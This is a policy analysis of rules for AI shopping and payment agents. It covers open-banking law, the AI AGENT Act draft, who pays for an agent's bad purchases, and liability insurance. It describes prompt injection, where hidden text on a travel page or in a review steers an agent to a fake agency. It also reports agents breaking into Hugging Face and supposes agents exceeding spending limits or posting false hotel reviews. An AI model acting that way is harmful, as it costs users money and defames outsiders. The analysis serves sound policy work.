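Of the four tests, the directive did best on durability and preserving the service. It replaced anonymous logins to payment accounts with identified ones, and EU legislators provisionally agreed in November 2025 on a successor that keeps the same basic arrangement. The directive did worst on compliance. The European Commission's 2023 proposal for the successor listed banned obstacles, which suggests that a general duty to cooperate had not been enough.

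Private contracts were enough to make the apps popular in the United States without an access rule. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, estimated in 2023 that at least 100 million Americans had given an outside company access to their accounts. But the contracts let banks set the price of access, and shared passwords were much slower to disappear. Scraping still made up about half of these companies' attempts to collect data in 2022, down from about 80% in 2019.

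### Section 1033 and the fight over fees

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, requires banks to give consumers their account data on request, subject to rules from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The agency took 14 years to write the rules. It asked for information in 2016, published principles in 2017 and gave notice of a possible rule in 2020, according to Patomak's *CFPB Begins 1033 Rulemaking to Set Standards*.

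The final rule of October 2024 resembled the part of the European system that covers reading account data. Banks would have to provide the data free through an API, and apps could use it only as needed to provide the service the customer had chosen. The rule did not require banks to let apps start payments. The deadlines ran from 2026 for the largest banks to 2030 for the smallest.

Banking groups sued immediately. The law's definition of a consumer includes "an agent, trustee, or representative" acting for a person. Banks argued, among other things, that this meant someone with a close legal duty to the customer, such as a guardian, and not any app the customer had clicked on. The Consumer Bankers Association wrote in its letter to the CFPB that the rule extended "well beyond the statutory requirements".

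The CFPB's new leadership at first agreed that the rule was unlawful, but in July 2025 it told the court it would rewrite the rule instead. Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration* suggests that lobbying by financial technology firms may have contributed to the change, because banks had begun to announce fees that the 2024 rule would have banned. Orrick's *The CFPB's PFDR Rule Revisited* (2025) explains that the agency then asked for comments on who can be a consumer's representative, whether banks may charge fees, and how to protect security and privacy. The agency received strongly conflicting answers.

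Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026) reported that the CFPB sent a proposed new rule to the White House for review in August 2026. Such reviews normally take up to 90 days, and the public can then comment before the agency decides on a final version. A court has stayed enforcement of the 2024 rule, according to Columbia Gorge News, so apps still depend on the access they can negotiate.

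In summer 2025, for example, JPMorgan sent proposed prices for data access to aggregators, companies such as Plaid that connect many apps to many banks. The prices would reportedly have cost Plaid about $300 million a year, over three-quarters of its 2024 revenue. JPMorgan later signed contracts with Plaid and three other companies that make more than 95% of the data requests it receives. EMARKETER's *How JPMorgan’s ‘open banking’ fees are playing out* reports that the four companies negotiated the prices down.

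Banks say they should be able to recover what they spend on building and protecting the connections. According to an internal JPMorgan memo, only 13% of the 1.89 billion requests in June 2025 were linked to something a customer was doing at the time. Stripe's head of litigation, in a letter quoted by Payments Dive, called the largest banks' pricing "extortionate" and warned that it would do lasting damage before the CFPB could finish its work.

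Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Data Fees Take Center Stage in Open Banking Battle* (2025) reports that both sides cited the same fees as evidence. The JPMorgan contracts show that large aggregators can bargain, but they are little evidence of how a new app would fare. Some banks also want to choose the intermediary. Wells Fargo and PNC have insisted that apps go through bank-backed companies such as Akoya, according to Tearsheet's *Who owns the customer*. American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux* reports that Akoya told the CFPB that banks should be able to charge.

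The new rule may let banks charge only when an app exceeds a set number of requests. This would fit the banks' argument about costs fairly well, since the apps that check accounts constantly would pay the most. But it would help little if regulators set the free allowance below what an ordinary budgeting app needs.

### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

In June 2026 Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, published a draft law that would give AI agents a right of access to large online platforms. The draft, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026), calls such software a "custodial user agent". The user must expressly authorise the agent, and the authorisation must be transparent, documented, limited in scope and easy to revoke.

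A platform would have to allow these agents if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. It would have to build an interface that let an agent buy things, post, manage the user's content and change account settings "on the same terms as a user". Any platform with its own agent would have to give competing agents an equivalent connection. Amazon would probably have to allow Muse, and Meta would have to allow other companies' agents on Facebook. An aide gave the example of an outside agent buying from Facebook Marketplace, according to PYMNTS's *Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (2026).

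An agent's provider would first register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. The FTC could let providers register by declaring that they comply, and it or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate them. The bill does not clearly stop an agent from gaining access during the evaluation. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), from Warner's office, nevertheless presents registration as protection against malicious apps and cites the personality quiz that collected Facebook users' data for Cambridge Analytica.

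The agent would owe its user duties like those of a trustee or lawyer, and the user could not waive them. It could not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It would have to act as carefully as a prudent person and keep records the user could see. It could not pass its authority to another company's agent without specific permission or use the user's data for advertising or profiling.

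An agent that recommended a more expensive hotel because the hotel paid a commission would break the duty of loyalty. But Warner's office would allow commissions if the agent still put the user first, and would also allow advertisements that do not rely on tracking. It could be hard to tell whether an agent has put the user first when two hotels are about equally good and only one pays a commission.

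The draft places these duties on the agent, which is software and cannot pay a fine. The agent's provider must take "reasonable measures" to make it comply, and is liable for "a pattern or practice" of violations. Another clause, which does not mention a pattern, lets the FTC remove a provider from the register if its agent has violated the duties. The draft therefore leaves unclear what would happen to a careful provider whose agent made one very expensive mistake.

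### The limits on access

Several clauses in the draft narrow the right, although it has no list of exempt businesses. Platforms below the threshold have no obligations to agents. Even a very large platform can refuse an agent if its provider has not registered, it repeatedly helps with fraud, or its user has withdrawn consent. An agent also gets no more access than its user has.

Platforms could also set their own security and privacy standards if these were reasonably necessary and filed publicly with the FTC. A platform that rejected an agent would have to explain why to both the provider and the FTC, and give the provider time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. The agent could remain shut out during that time. On appeal, the FTC could overrule the platform if its decision was arbitrary or unsupported by the information it had submitted. This is much better for agents than ByteDance's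 protocol for the Doubao phone, which let apps refuse without giving a reason, but a startup could still miss a shopping season while it waited for the appeal.

The draft also preserves existing federal privacy and security laws. Its list of these laws does not name the CFAA but ends with "any other privacy or security provision of Federal law". A platform could argue that this phrase covers the CFAA and sue an agent it had rejected. Congress could prevent that dispute by stating whether registered agents have authorisation under the CFAA.

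### Progress since June

Warner introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* on 21 July, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee (U.S. Senate, 2026). On the same day, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Warner cited the attack in support of his package of AI bills. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the introduced bill has the same main parts as the draft, and expects the committee to change it.

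Progress on Warner's bill could be slow. It builds on his ACCESS Act, first introduced in 2019 to open up social networks, which Congress has not passed. The subject is also new to Congress, since the June draft was the first for a federal law on agentic AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*.

### The draft and the EU directive compared

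| Question | EU directive | AI AGENT Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who must give access? | Every provider of online payment accounts | Platforms with over 50 million US customers or subscribers |
| What can the software do? | Read payment accounts or start payments | Nearly anything the user can do |
| Who approves it? | A national financial regulator, beforehand | The FTC, possibly on the provider's own declaration |
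| Must the provider have insurance? | Yes, or a similar guarantee | No |
| How does it prove its identity? | A digital certificate | Rules and standards still to come |
| Can the platform charge? | Not for required access | Yes, for heavy use, in proportion to cost, complexity and risk |
| When can the platform refuse? | On evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access | No registration, repeated fraud, withdrawn consent or failed security standards |
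| Can the provider reuse the data? | Only for the requested service | Only for the delegated service, and never for advertising |
| Who bears a loss? | The bank refunds first, then recovers from a company at fault | A working group would make proposals |

The draft gives agents far more power than the directive gives payment apps, but requires less proof that their providers are trustworthy. Its loyalty duty is stricter than anything in the directive, but doesn't ensure that a provider can compensate a user whose agent has spent their savings. An insurance requirement would be simple to add.

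Another difference, which could matter more, is that the EU requires permission for any company that reads customers' payment accounts as a business, whatever technique it uses, while the American draft requires registration only for using the new access channel. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser and visit a platform as the user, which is how Perplexity's Comet shops on Amazon. Such an agent might avoid both registration and the duty of loyalty by using only the platform's ordinary pages. The Ninth Circuit's August ruling makes that less risky under hacking law. Congress could close the gap by applying the duties to any company that offers agents to the public, however those agents connect.

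The timetable also looks optimistic, given that the EU needed nearly four years for banks alone. Platforms would have to publish instructions for connecting within 120 days of the law's passage. The federal standards institute, NIST, would have 180 days to identify technical standards, and the FTC would have a year to write the main rules. Platforms could therefore have to publish their instructions before anyone had settled how the connections should work.

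### Why websites are harder than banks

Almost all bank accounts have a balance and a list of payments with dates, amounts and names, so one technical standard can serve many banks. A clothes shop has sizes and return rules, while an airline has seat maps, baggage fees and fares that change while the customer is deciding. Checkout protocols already cover the simplest purchases, but a right for agents to do everything a user can do would need a much larger standard and constant updates.

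Unlike most websites, banks also had regulators who knew them well and could inspect them. The 50 million threshold makes regulation more manageable by limiting it to a small number of platforms, but it leaves most of the web free to refuse AI agents. Whether a company meets the threshold may also depend on who is counted. Delta, where Muse users have had trouble, carries about 200 million passengers a year, or roughly 17 million a month, so it would fall well short unless the FTC counted everyone in its frequent-flyer programme.

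Comparing agents' results would be a practical way to check compliance. If Amazon's own agent completed 95% of its orders and registered competitors' agents completed 60%, the FTC would have a reason to investigate. The competitors' agents might be worse, so the FTC could run the same agent through both Amazon's own connection and the one competitors use. European regulators similarly compare a bank's API with the website its customers use.

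### Who should license agents?

The FTC has slightly over 1,000 staff to cover most of the US economy, and it mainly investigates companies after something has gone wrong. Checking thousands of agents before and after each update would be a different job. The draft would let independent certification bodies do some of the checking. No body could get most of its revenue from a single provider or platform, but it could still get all of its revenue from agent companies as a group, which would give it little reason to refuse them certification.

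Financial regulators already supervise companies that move money, so they could license agents that make payments and leave the FTC to register other agents. Warner has separately asked the Treasury to develop rules for agents in financial services, according to Biometric Update's *US senator’s draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents*. In Europe, an agent company probably already needs a payment licence if it starts payments from users' bank accounts, but it may not need one if it types a card number into a shop's checkout.

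People who run their own agents need different rules. The draft's definition of a provider includes users who operate an agent only for themselves, so someone running OpenClaw on a laptop would have to register with the FTC before using the regulated access. The EU directive requires licenses for businesses that serve other people, so a customer who writes a script for their own account doesn't need one. Automatic registration for personal use, with low limits on spending and requests, would let individuals use the regulated access without requiring the FTC to evaluate each of them.

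### What should access cost?

Free access encourages new apps, but it gives the platform no reason to improve the connection. The European Commission's review of the directive estimated that banks had spent about €2.2 billion building their APIs. If fees are unlimited, however, a platform can use them to price out a competitor. The draft AI AGENT Act allows charges for heavy use but lets an agent's provider ask the FTC to review those charges.

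Suppose that serving 1,000 requests costs a travel site 10 cents (an invented figure). A person who books a flight might load 20 pages, which costs the site a fifth of a cent. An agent that checks the fare every minute for a week makes 10,080 requests, which cost the site about $1. If the site charged the agent's provider at cost after the first 1,000 requests each week, the provider would owe 91 cents. If the agent checked every 15 minutes instead, the provider would owe nothing. This charge would discourage wasteful requests and keep ordinary shopping free.

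It would not compensate the site for lost advertising, which is a much larger sum for Amazon. The draft ties fees to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access, and a platform would have to stretch that wording to include advertisements that an agent ignores. A good reason to exclude them is that an agent that was better at finding the cheapest product would otherwise have to pay more. Platforms may respond by raising sellers' fees, so shoppers could still pay part of the cost.

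### Separate permissions for reading and paying

The EU's separation of reading data from making payments also suits AI agents, because it fits how much the surveyed shoppers were willing to delegate. The draft requires limits on the scope of an agent's authority and lets the FTC set special terms for particular kinds of business, but it does not require users to grant permission to read and permission to pay separately.

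Shopping accounts would need a third permission for changing settings. An agent that can change the delivery address, password or contact email can help a thief take over an account without buying anything. Read access also carries risks. A shopping account reveals medicines and gifts as well as prices, and an agent may come across hidden instructions in a product review. If the agent follows them, the damage is limited to what it can disclose when it has only read access, but it could also spend the user's money if it has permission to pay.

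Europe's rule that customers confirm each payment would stop an agent from buying a fare overnight. Britain has developed an alternative for bank payments in which the customer confirms a mandate once, with a maximum for each payment and each month, and a licensed company can then start payments within those limits. Since 2022 the largest banks have had to offer this for transfers between a customer's own accounts. The bank enforces the limits itself, which matters because an AI agent that has followed a stranger's hidden instruction may ignore a limit stored in its own software.

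## Who pays when an agent's purchase goes wrong

A bank that enforces spending limits can stop some of an agent's mistakes, but others will fall within the limits or happen where nobody has set any. Suppose a user asks an AI agent for a refundable flight to Denver for under $200, and the agent buys a non-refundable one for $640 with the user's saved card. The user could try to recover the money from the airline, the bank that issued the card or the company that makes the agent.

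The size of the loss depends on what the agent should have done. If a refundable flight was available for $190 and the user still takes the trip, the user has lost $450 and the right to cancel. If no such flight existed, the agent should have bought nothing, and a user who has no use for the ticket has lost the full $640.

### The claim against the airline

The airline will say it has a valid contract. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law that every US state except New York has adopted. Its definition of an "electronic agent" covers any program that acts without a person reviewing what it does, which is broad enough to include an AI agent. Under Michigan's version (2000), two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions".

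The user therefore can't cancel just because no person approved the purchase. Federal law gives the user a slightly better argument. The law firm Baker McKenzie points out that the E-SIGN Act of 2000 protects an agent's contract only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", so the user could argue that a purchase at more than three times the limit was not theirs. But the airline saw a real customer's name and a working card, and knew nothing about the limit. It can argue that the agent had apparent authority, which exists when a person's conduct leads someone else to reasonably believe that an agent may act for them. The airline has the better argument unless it had some reason to know about the limit.

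The model law also lets a person cancel a transaction if they made a mistake while dealing with another party's automated system and the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must report the mistake promptly and return what they received, without having benefited from it. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* treats this right as a serious risk for companies whose agents buy without asking for confirmation, because a contract cannot remove it. The right is hard to apply to the Denver ticket, however, because the user made no mistake on the airline's site, and the site probably showed the agent the price and refund terms before the agent paid.

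Many US airlines let customers cancel within 24 hours of booking if the flight is at least a week away. A user who reads the confirmation of an agent's booking the same day may therefore be able to get the money back without having to prove anything about the agent.

### When the airline's own chatbot is wrong

The airline's position is much weaker if its own software caused the mistake. Suppose the agent asked the airline's chatbot whether the $640 ticket was refundable, and the chatbot wrongly said yes. The closest precedent is Moffatt v. Air Canada, the 2024 Canadian case about a chatbot's wrong answer on bereavement discounts.

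The chatbot's answer had linked to a page on the airline's site that contradicted it. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that the passenger, Jake Moffatt, had no reason to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The ruling does not bind other courts, and Moffatt had read the chatbot's answer himself. If an AI agent had read it for him instead, a court would also have to decide whether he had relied on it. The principle that a company is responsible for its own software is more widely accepted. *Custobots and consumer law* (Malloch and Rust, 2026) notes that Britain's competition authority applies consumer law whether a person or a bot makes the decision.

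### What the bank must refund

Two US laws limit what customers lose when someone else uses their payment details. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 covers debit cards and transfers from bank accounts, and the Truth in Lending Act covers credit cards. Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a US banking trade group, sets out the limits. For a $640 payment, they work as follows:

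| How the $640 payment happened | Most the user loses with a debit card | Most the user loses with a credit card |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used stolen details, and the user told the bank within two days of finding out | $50 | $50 |
| A thief used stolen details, and the user told the bank three weeks after finding out | $500 | $50 |
| The agent used details that the user had given it | Probably $640 | Probably $640, unless the user wins a dispute with the airline |

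The big card networks go further than the law by promising that customers will lose nothing to thieves. The bankers' association warns that agents looking for lower fees may use newer payment systems, such as those based on cryptocurrency, which may not offer the same protection.

The last row of the table shows the gap in the law. Under the debit-card rules, if a customer gives their card or login to someone else, that person's payments count as authorised, even if they go beyond what the customer wanted, until the customer tells the bank that the person may no longer pay. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, applies the same rule to AI agents and treats the matter as largely settled. The bankers' association is less sure that connecting an agent to an account counts as handing over a card.

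That doubt may not help the customer much. A debit payment is unauthorised only if someone other than the customer started it. If the agent is a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held under hacking law in Perplexity's case, the customer started the payment. If the agent's maker started it, the customer's claim would probably still be weak, because the customer had given the maker the card details. A court could still interpret a consumer protection law more generously than a hacking law, but that would mean departing from the most natural reading.

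A customer who paid by credit card can also dispute a purchase that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The card issuer must investigate, and if it sides with the customer, it usually takes the money back from the seller. Goodwin expects some customers to claim a delivery problem when they simply dislike what their agent chose. In the Denver example, the airline delivered the ticket it had advertised, so the dispute should fail. If it succeeded, the airline would pay for a mistake it didn't make and couldn't have noticed. Large sellers can use contracts to pass such losses on to agent companies, but small shops usually can't. A shop with too many disputes can also lose its ability to take cards.

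Banks also lack the information to judge these cases. A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper had authorised, a problem discussed at a banking conference covered in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The Denver purchase would look to the bank like any other $640 fare. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, argues that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge", but under US payment law, mostly only the authorisation to spend matters.

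### The claim against the agent's maker

The user's strongest argument is against the company that made the agent, because the agent ignored two explicit instructions. Goodwin describes a harder case, in which an agent books a connecting flight within every limit the user set but leaves only one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user never mentioned connection times, so a court would have to decide whether "a ticket I can actually use" was an implied condition. No statute settles such disputes, and the result would depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

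The maker's terms of service will probably say that the user is responsible for all purchases. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that courts may refuse to enforce such terms under a doctrine against grossly unfair contracts. A recent California law also stops companies from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Baker McKenzie explains that they can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or partly the user's fault.

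Finding a practical way to sue is a bigger problem for customers than winning. Product liability law generally covers injuries and damaged property, not a bad purchase. Many online services require private arbitration and bar customers from bringing claims as a group, and a lawyer would cost more than $640. People at a symposium held by the bankers' association doubted that many users would pursue small claims. Moffatt's case shows that a cheap tribunal can help, but his claim for a few hundred dollars took more than a year. A company whose agent makes the same mistake 10,000 times may therefore face only a few claims.

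### When hidden instructions mislead the agent

Suppose a fraudster puts invisible text on a travel page that tells AI agents to book through a fake agency, and the agent sends the agency $640. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, warns that fraudsters now need to fool only the AI that people ask for help.

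US law treats two versions of this fraud very differently, even if the user is equally careful and loses the same amount to the same thief. Under CFPB guidance, a transfer is unauthorised if a thief makes it with login details that were stolen from the customer or obtained by tricking them. If the hidden text makes the agent reveal the user's bank login, and the thief uses it to take the money, the user has a good claim to the $50 limit. If the same text makes the agent send the money itself, the bank can say the payment was authorised because it came from software the user had chosen to connect.

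A user who paid by credit card is in a better position. Because the fake agency never supplied a ticket, the card issuer can reclaim the money from the agency's bank, which usually bears the loss if the agency has disappeared. A user whose agent paid by bank transfer has no equivalent right in the United States.

### Britain's rule for bank-transfer scams

Britain has already dealt with a similar gap. In an authorised push payment scam, a fraudster persuades someone to send money from their own account, for example by posing as a landlord. The victim authorised the payment, so the rules on unauthorised payments did not apply. Many large banks refunded some victims under a voluntary code, but in 2023 firms outside the code returned only 17% of the money their customers lost.

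Since 7 October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of these scams. The victim's own firm normally pays within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and may deduct up to £100. It then recovers half from the firm that received the money. Firms can refuse claims from customers who were not careful enough, unless a vulnerability made the scam harder for them to spot. The rule does not cover international transfers, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or ordinary disputes about goods and services.

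The rule appears to have reduced fraud as well as compensating victims. Before it, firms that held fraudsters' accounts generally paid nothing. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, estimates that losses to these scams were 21% (£73 million) lower in the rule's first year than in 2023. The rule applied to every firm at once, so there were no unaffected firms for comparison. Differences between firms are better evidence. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that ratio by between 52% and 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by no more than 23%.

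The share of all losses that firms reimbursed to victims also rose, from 54% to 65%. For claims that the rule covers, the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) puts the share at 88%, or £316 million in the first 18 months.

Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, less than the £73 million fall in losses. But the rule's benefits may be smaller if some of the fraud moved to international scams, which the rule does not cover. Losses to those scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier Economics estimates that if the rule caused that entire increase, its net effect was between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain a year, even after allowing for scams that victims had not yet reported. Frontier still thinks the rule was probably worthwhile, because fraud would otherwise have grown.

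### Did refunds make people careless?

The evidence so far does not show that customers take more risks when they expect a refund, as banks had worried they would. Firms rejected about 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, and that share has recently fallen. They rejected about 0.2% because the supposed victim had made up the scam.

Those figures are weak evidence of how careful people are, because firms told Frontier Economics they found the standard of care hard to apply even when they thought a customer had been careless. The best reason to doubt the worry is that only 24% of consumers knew the rule existed in January 2025. People cannot rely on protection they have not heard of, but their behaviour could change as more of them learn about it. The number of scam payments did rise again in spring and summer 2025, mostly in low-value scams such as fake goods for sale.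 Some of that rise may be due to fraudsters asking for several small payments instead of one large one.

### Adapting the British rule to agents

The buyer would not get a refund for the Denver ticket under the British rule, because a real airline supplied it and the dispute is about its terms. It is less clear whether the rule covers the payment to the fake agency, because it protects consumers whom a fraudster has deceived into authorising a payment, and here the fraudster deceived the software. If the rule did apply to a £500 transfer, the two payment firms would pay £250 each, before any deduction, and the agent's maker would pay nothing, even though it is the company best able to train the agent to ignore hidden instructions.

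Frontier Economics heard a similar complaint about the existing rule, which makes banks pay for scams that often start on social media or by phone. A version for agents could make the agent's maker share the cost and refund purchases that break an explicit limit. If one purchase in 1,000 went wrong in this way at an average cost of $450 (both invented figures), refunds would cost the maker an average of 45 cents per purchase. If one in 50 did, they would cost $9 per purchase, which would give the maker a strong reason to improve the agent or make it ask before paying.

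A refund rule like this could also encourage false claims, since a user who regrets a purchase could say the agent misunderstood. A small deduction like Britain's £100 would discourage some of these, though £100 is too much for a service that mostly buys groceries. The maker would also need a reliable record of what the user asked for.

### What a signed mandate would prove

Payment companies are building such records. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses "mandates", which are digital documents with a cryptographic signature that reveals any later change. For a purchase that the user will not be there to approve, it was designed to work like this:

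1. The user signs an intent mandate with conditions, such as a refundable flight to Denver for no more than $200.
2. The agent finds a flight, and a cart mandate records the exact ticket, seller and price.
3. A payment mandate tells the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

Visa has separate rules for companies that offer agent payments. According to Goodwin, they must register with Visa, verify the user's instruction, apply controls that match it and keep records of each transaction. Following these rules should protect a company from Visa's fines, but not from a customer's claim that the agent exceeded its authority.

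A mandate would make the Denver dispute much easier to resolve. A participant that checked the mandate could automatically compare $640 with $200 and stop the payment. If the airline had received the mandate and sold the ticket anyway, it could hardly argue that the agent appeared to have authority. If only the agent's maker had seen the mandate, it would be strong evidence against the maker.

The record has limits, though. The agent usually turns the user's sentence into formal conditions. If it turned "refundable" into "changeable" and the user signed without noticing, the mandate would support the wrong side in a dispute. A mandate also can't show that a seller is honest. A fake agency could meet every condition by advertising a refundable flight for $190. An investigator would need a log of the pages the agent read to find out whether hidden text had led it to that agency. The agent's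 maker would probably hold that log, and it may be the defendant.

Even a perfect record of what happened doesn't determine who pays. If the mandate proves that the agent broke the limit, the debit-card rules may still treat the payment as authorised because the user gave the agent the card. Lawmakers or the card networks would have to change the rule on who pays.

### What regulators say

US regulators have said very little about agent payments. In January 2026 the bankers' association reported that federal agencies had issued no specific guidance on them. It thought new rules were unlikely soon and suggested that the industry write its own. In November, Chargeflow, a company that helps shops fight card disputes, had still found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents.

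Britain is considering changes to its rules, but its steps so far do not settle who pays for the Denver ticket. In March the FCA, its financial regulator, said it would look at whether agent payments need new regulation (Payment Expert, 2026). In July the UK government acknowledged that its payment rules predate AI, and asked whether those on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. The FCA followed with guidance in November. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that firms whose agents move money or arrange loans must work out which of these activities need the FCA's permission.

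EU law is more generous once a payment counts as unauthorised. In October 2026 the EU's top court considered the case of a Polish woman who had typed her banking details into a fake website and lost about €700. Her bank refused a refund because it thought she had been grossly negligent. The Court of Justice's *Payment services* (2026) explains that the bank must refund the customer first, normally by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports its suspicion to the authorities. It can then try to recover the money by proving gross negligence. This rule would greatly help a user whose agent leaked a password, because the bank, not the customer, would have to sue. But if the agent made the payment itself, the user would first have to show that it was unauthorised.

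The EU's new Payment Services Regulation extends bank refunds to customers who were tricked into authorising a payment by a fraudster posing as their bank. In certain cases, online platforms where the fraud started must repay the banks, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. The platforms' duty to repay is a useful precedent for charging agent companies, but the refund right would not cover payments to a fake travel agency. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, finds that the EU's existing rules barely address how the user, the agent's provider and the seller should share the loss when an agent buys the wrong product by mistake.

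The EU's member states adopted the regulation on 29 October, a parliamentary committee backed it on 1 December, and a final vote is due on 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue* reports that the measures will take effect 18 to 21 months after publication, which means mid-2028 at the earliest.

One of its less noticed provisions could prevent more bad purchases than the refund rules would compensate. Europe requires two proofs of identity for online payments, but payments that the seller starts can be exempt. Berryman (2026), in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT*, argues that a purchase an agent makes at the customer's request will not qualify for this exemption. If so, the customer would see the $640 price on their phone before paying, but the agent could no longer buy a cheap fare while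 they slept. Customers could still authorize a seller in advance to take future payments, but that suits a monthly subscription better than a search across several airlines.

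## Insurance and liability for harm to outsiders

Agents can harm people who never chose to use one. Suppose a user tells an agent to get a refund from a small hotel, and the agent posts false claims about bedbugs on several review sites. The hotel has no contract with the agent's maker and no card payment to dispute. To get compensation, its owner would have to find out who sent the agent, show that this person or the maker is legally responsible, and hope that whoever is responsible can pay.

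A company that doesn't pay for the harm it causes outsiders can charge less than a rival that does, which makes deploying first more attractive. Most governments address this problem on the roads by requiring drivers to buy liability insurance, which pays the people they injure. Ride-hailing exposed a gap in that system because drivers used their own cars for paid work that their insurers had not agreed to cover.

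### The death of Sofia Liu

On 31 December 2013, an Uber driver hit a family on a pedestrian crossing in San Francisco, killing six-year-old Sofia Liu and seriously injuring her mother and brother. He had no passenger, but the family said he was logged in to Uber's app. Uber replied that its insurance did not cover drivers between rides, according to Insurance Journal's *Transportation Network Companies, Uber Gap Worries Insurers* (2014).

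California had legalised ride-hailing three months earlier and required companies to carry $1 million of cover while drivers were providing the service. It was unclear whether waiting for a request counted as providing the service. The driver's own policy might not pay either, since most personal car insurance excludes driving for hire. The California Department of Insurance warned of a small possibility that neither policy would pay, which would leave victims to claim against the driver's own assets.

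Commercial insurance could cost ten times as much as a personal policy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California regulator warns about gaps in ride-sharing insurance* (2014), so few people who drove for a few hours a week would have bought it. The manager of a Los Angeles taxi company told the newspaper that Uber was "shifting the cost of its business onto the general public". He was a competitor, but taxi companies did have to buy commercial insurance. The Liu family sued Uber, which settled in 2015 on undisclosed terms.

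### A minimum for each period of driving

In June 2014 California's utilities commission proposed requiring $1 million of insurance whenever a driver had a ride-hailing app open. Lyft objected that a driver waiting for a request might be running errands or drinking coffee. The California Senate Insurance Committee's bill analysis, *AB 2293 (Bonilla)* (2014), reports that ride-hailing companies also feared a high minimum for waiting drivers would raise their total insurance costs by 30% to 40%. Legislators settled on a lower amount for waiting drivers, and the law took effect on 1 July 2015.

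The California Department of Insurance's *New insurance rules for ride-share companies and drivers take effect today* (2015) sets out the original liability amounts, which still apply. Only the cover for crashes caused by uninsured or underinsured drivers has changed:

| Period | Liability cover for people the ride-hailing driver harms | Cover when an uninsured or underinsured driver is at fault |
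|---|---|---|
| One: app open, waiting for a request | $50,000 per injured person, $100,000 per incident and $30,000 for property, plus $200,000 of excess cover | No special requirement |
| Two: request accepted, driving to the passenger | $1 million | No special requirement |
| Three: passenger in the car | $1 million | Originally $1 million; since January 2026, $60,000 per person and $300,000 per incident |

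A pedestrian hit by a driver waiting for a request can claim against about $250,000 of required insurance, or $1 million if the driver accepted a request a second before the crash. A consumer group warned that drivers who switched off the app while heading to a busy area would have no cover under the rule. Taxi drivers' groups wanted commercial cover at all hours, which would have removed these distinctions but cost part-time drivers far more.

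California's *SB 371* cut required rideshare insurance in 2026. In *Reforming Insurance in California, and the Future of Rideshare in the State*, Uber argued that compulsory insurance took about a third of every fare in the state, and that the $1 million requirement was a major reason. The California Assembly Insurance Committee noted that nobody had data on suitable limits when legislators chose that figure in 2014. The cut mainly affects passengers and drivers hit by someone with little or no insurance. Pedestrians hit by an Uber driver have the same cover as before, although inflation has reduced its value by more than a quarter since 2015.

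### Why other states copied it

Legislators in 36 states introduced ride-hailing bills in the first three months of 2015, often with one version from the ride-hailing companies and another from insurers. Chamness (2015), who ran an insurance trade association, described how the two sides agreed on a model bill and so avoided fighting over each one. Uber, Lyft, State Farm, Allstate and several other insurers and associations signed it, according to Uber's *Introducing the TNC Insurance Compromise Model Bill*.

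The model bill let personal car insurers exclude ride-hailing, so they would not have to cover commercial driving at personal rates. Uber and Lyft kept the lower minimum coverage for drivers waiting for a ride request and got similar rules across the country. Victims no longer had to wait for the driver's personal insurer to refuse a claim before the ride-hailing policy paid. According to the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, at least 51 states and territories have passed insurance rules for ride-hailing, many based on this model.

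There are no good figures on how many victims would otherwise have gone unpaid. But the requirement has lasted more than a decade without ending the service, and insurers adapted quickly. In June 2014 the Senate committee's staff knew of no policy for drivers that recognised ride-hailing, but the state had approved two by the day the law took effect.

### Uber's self-driving cars

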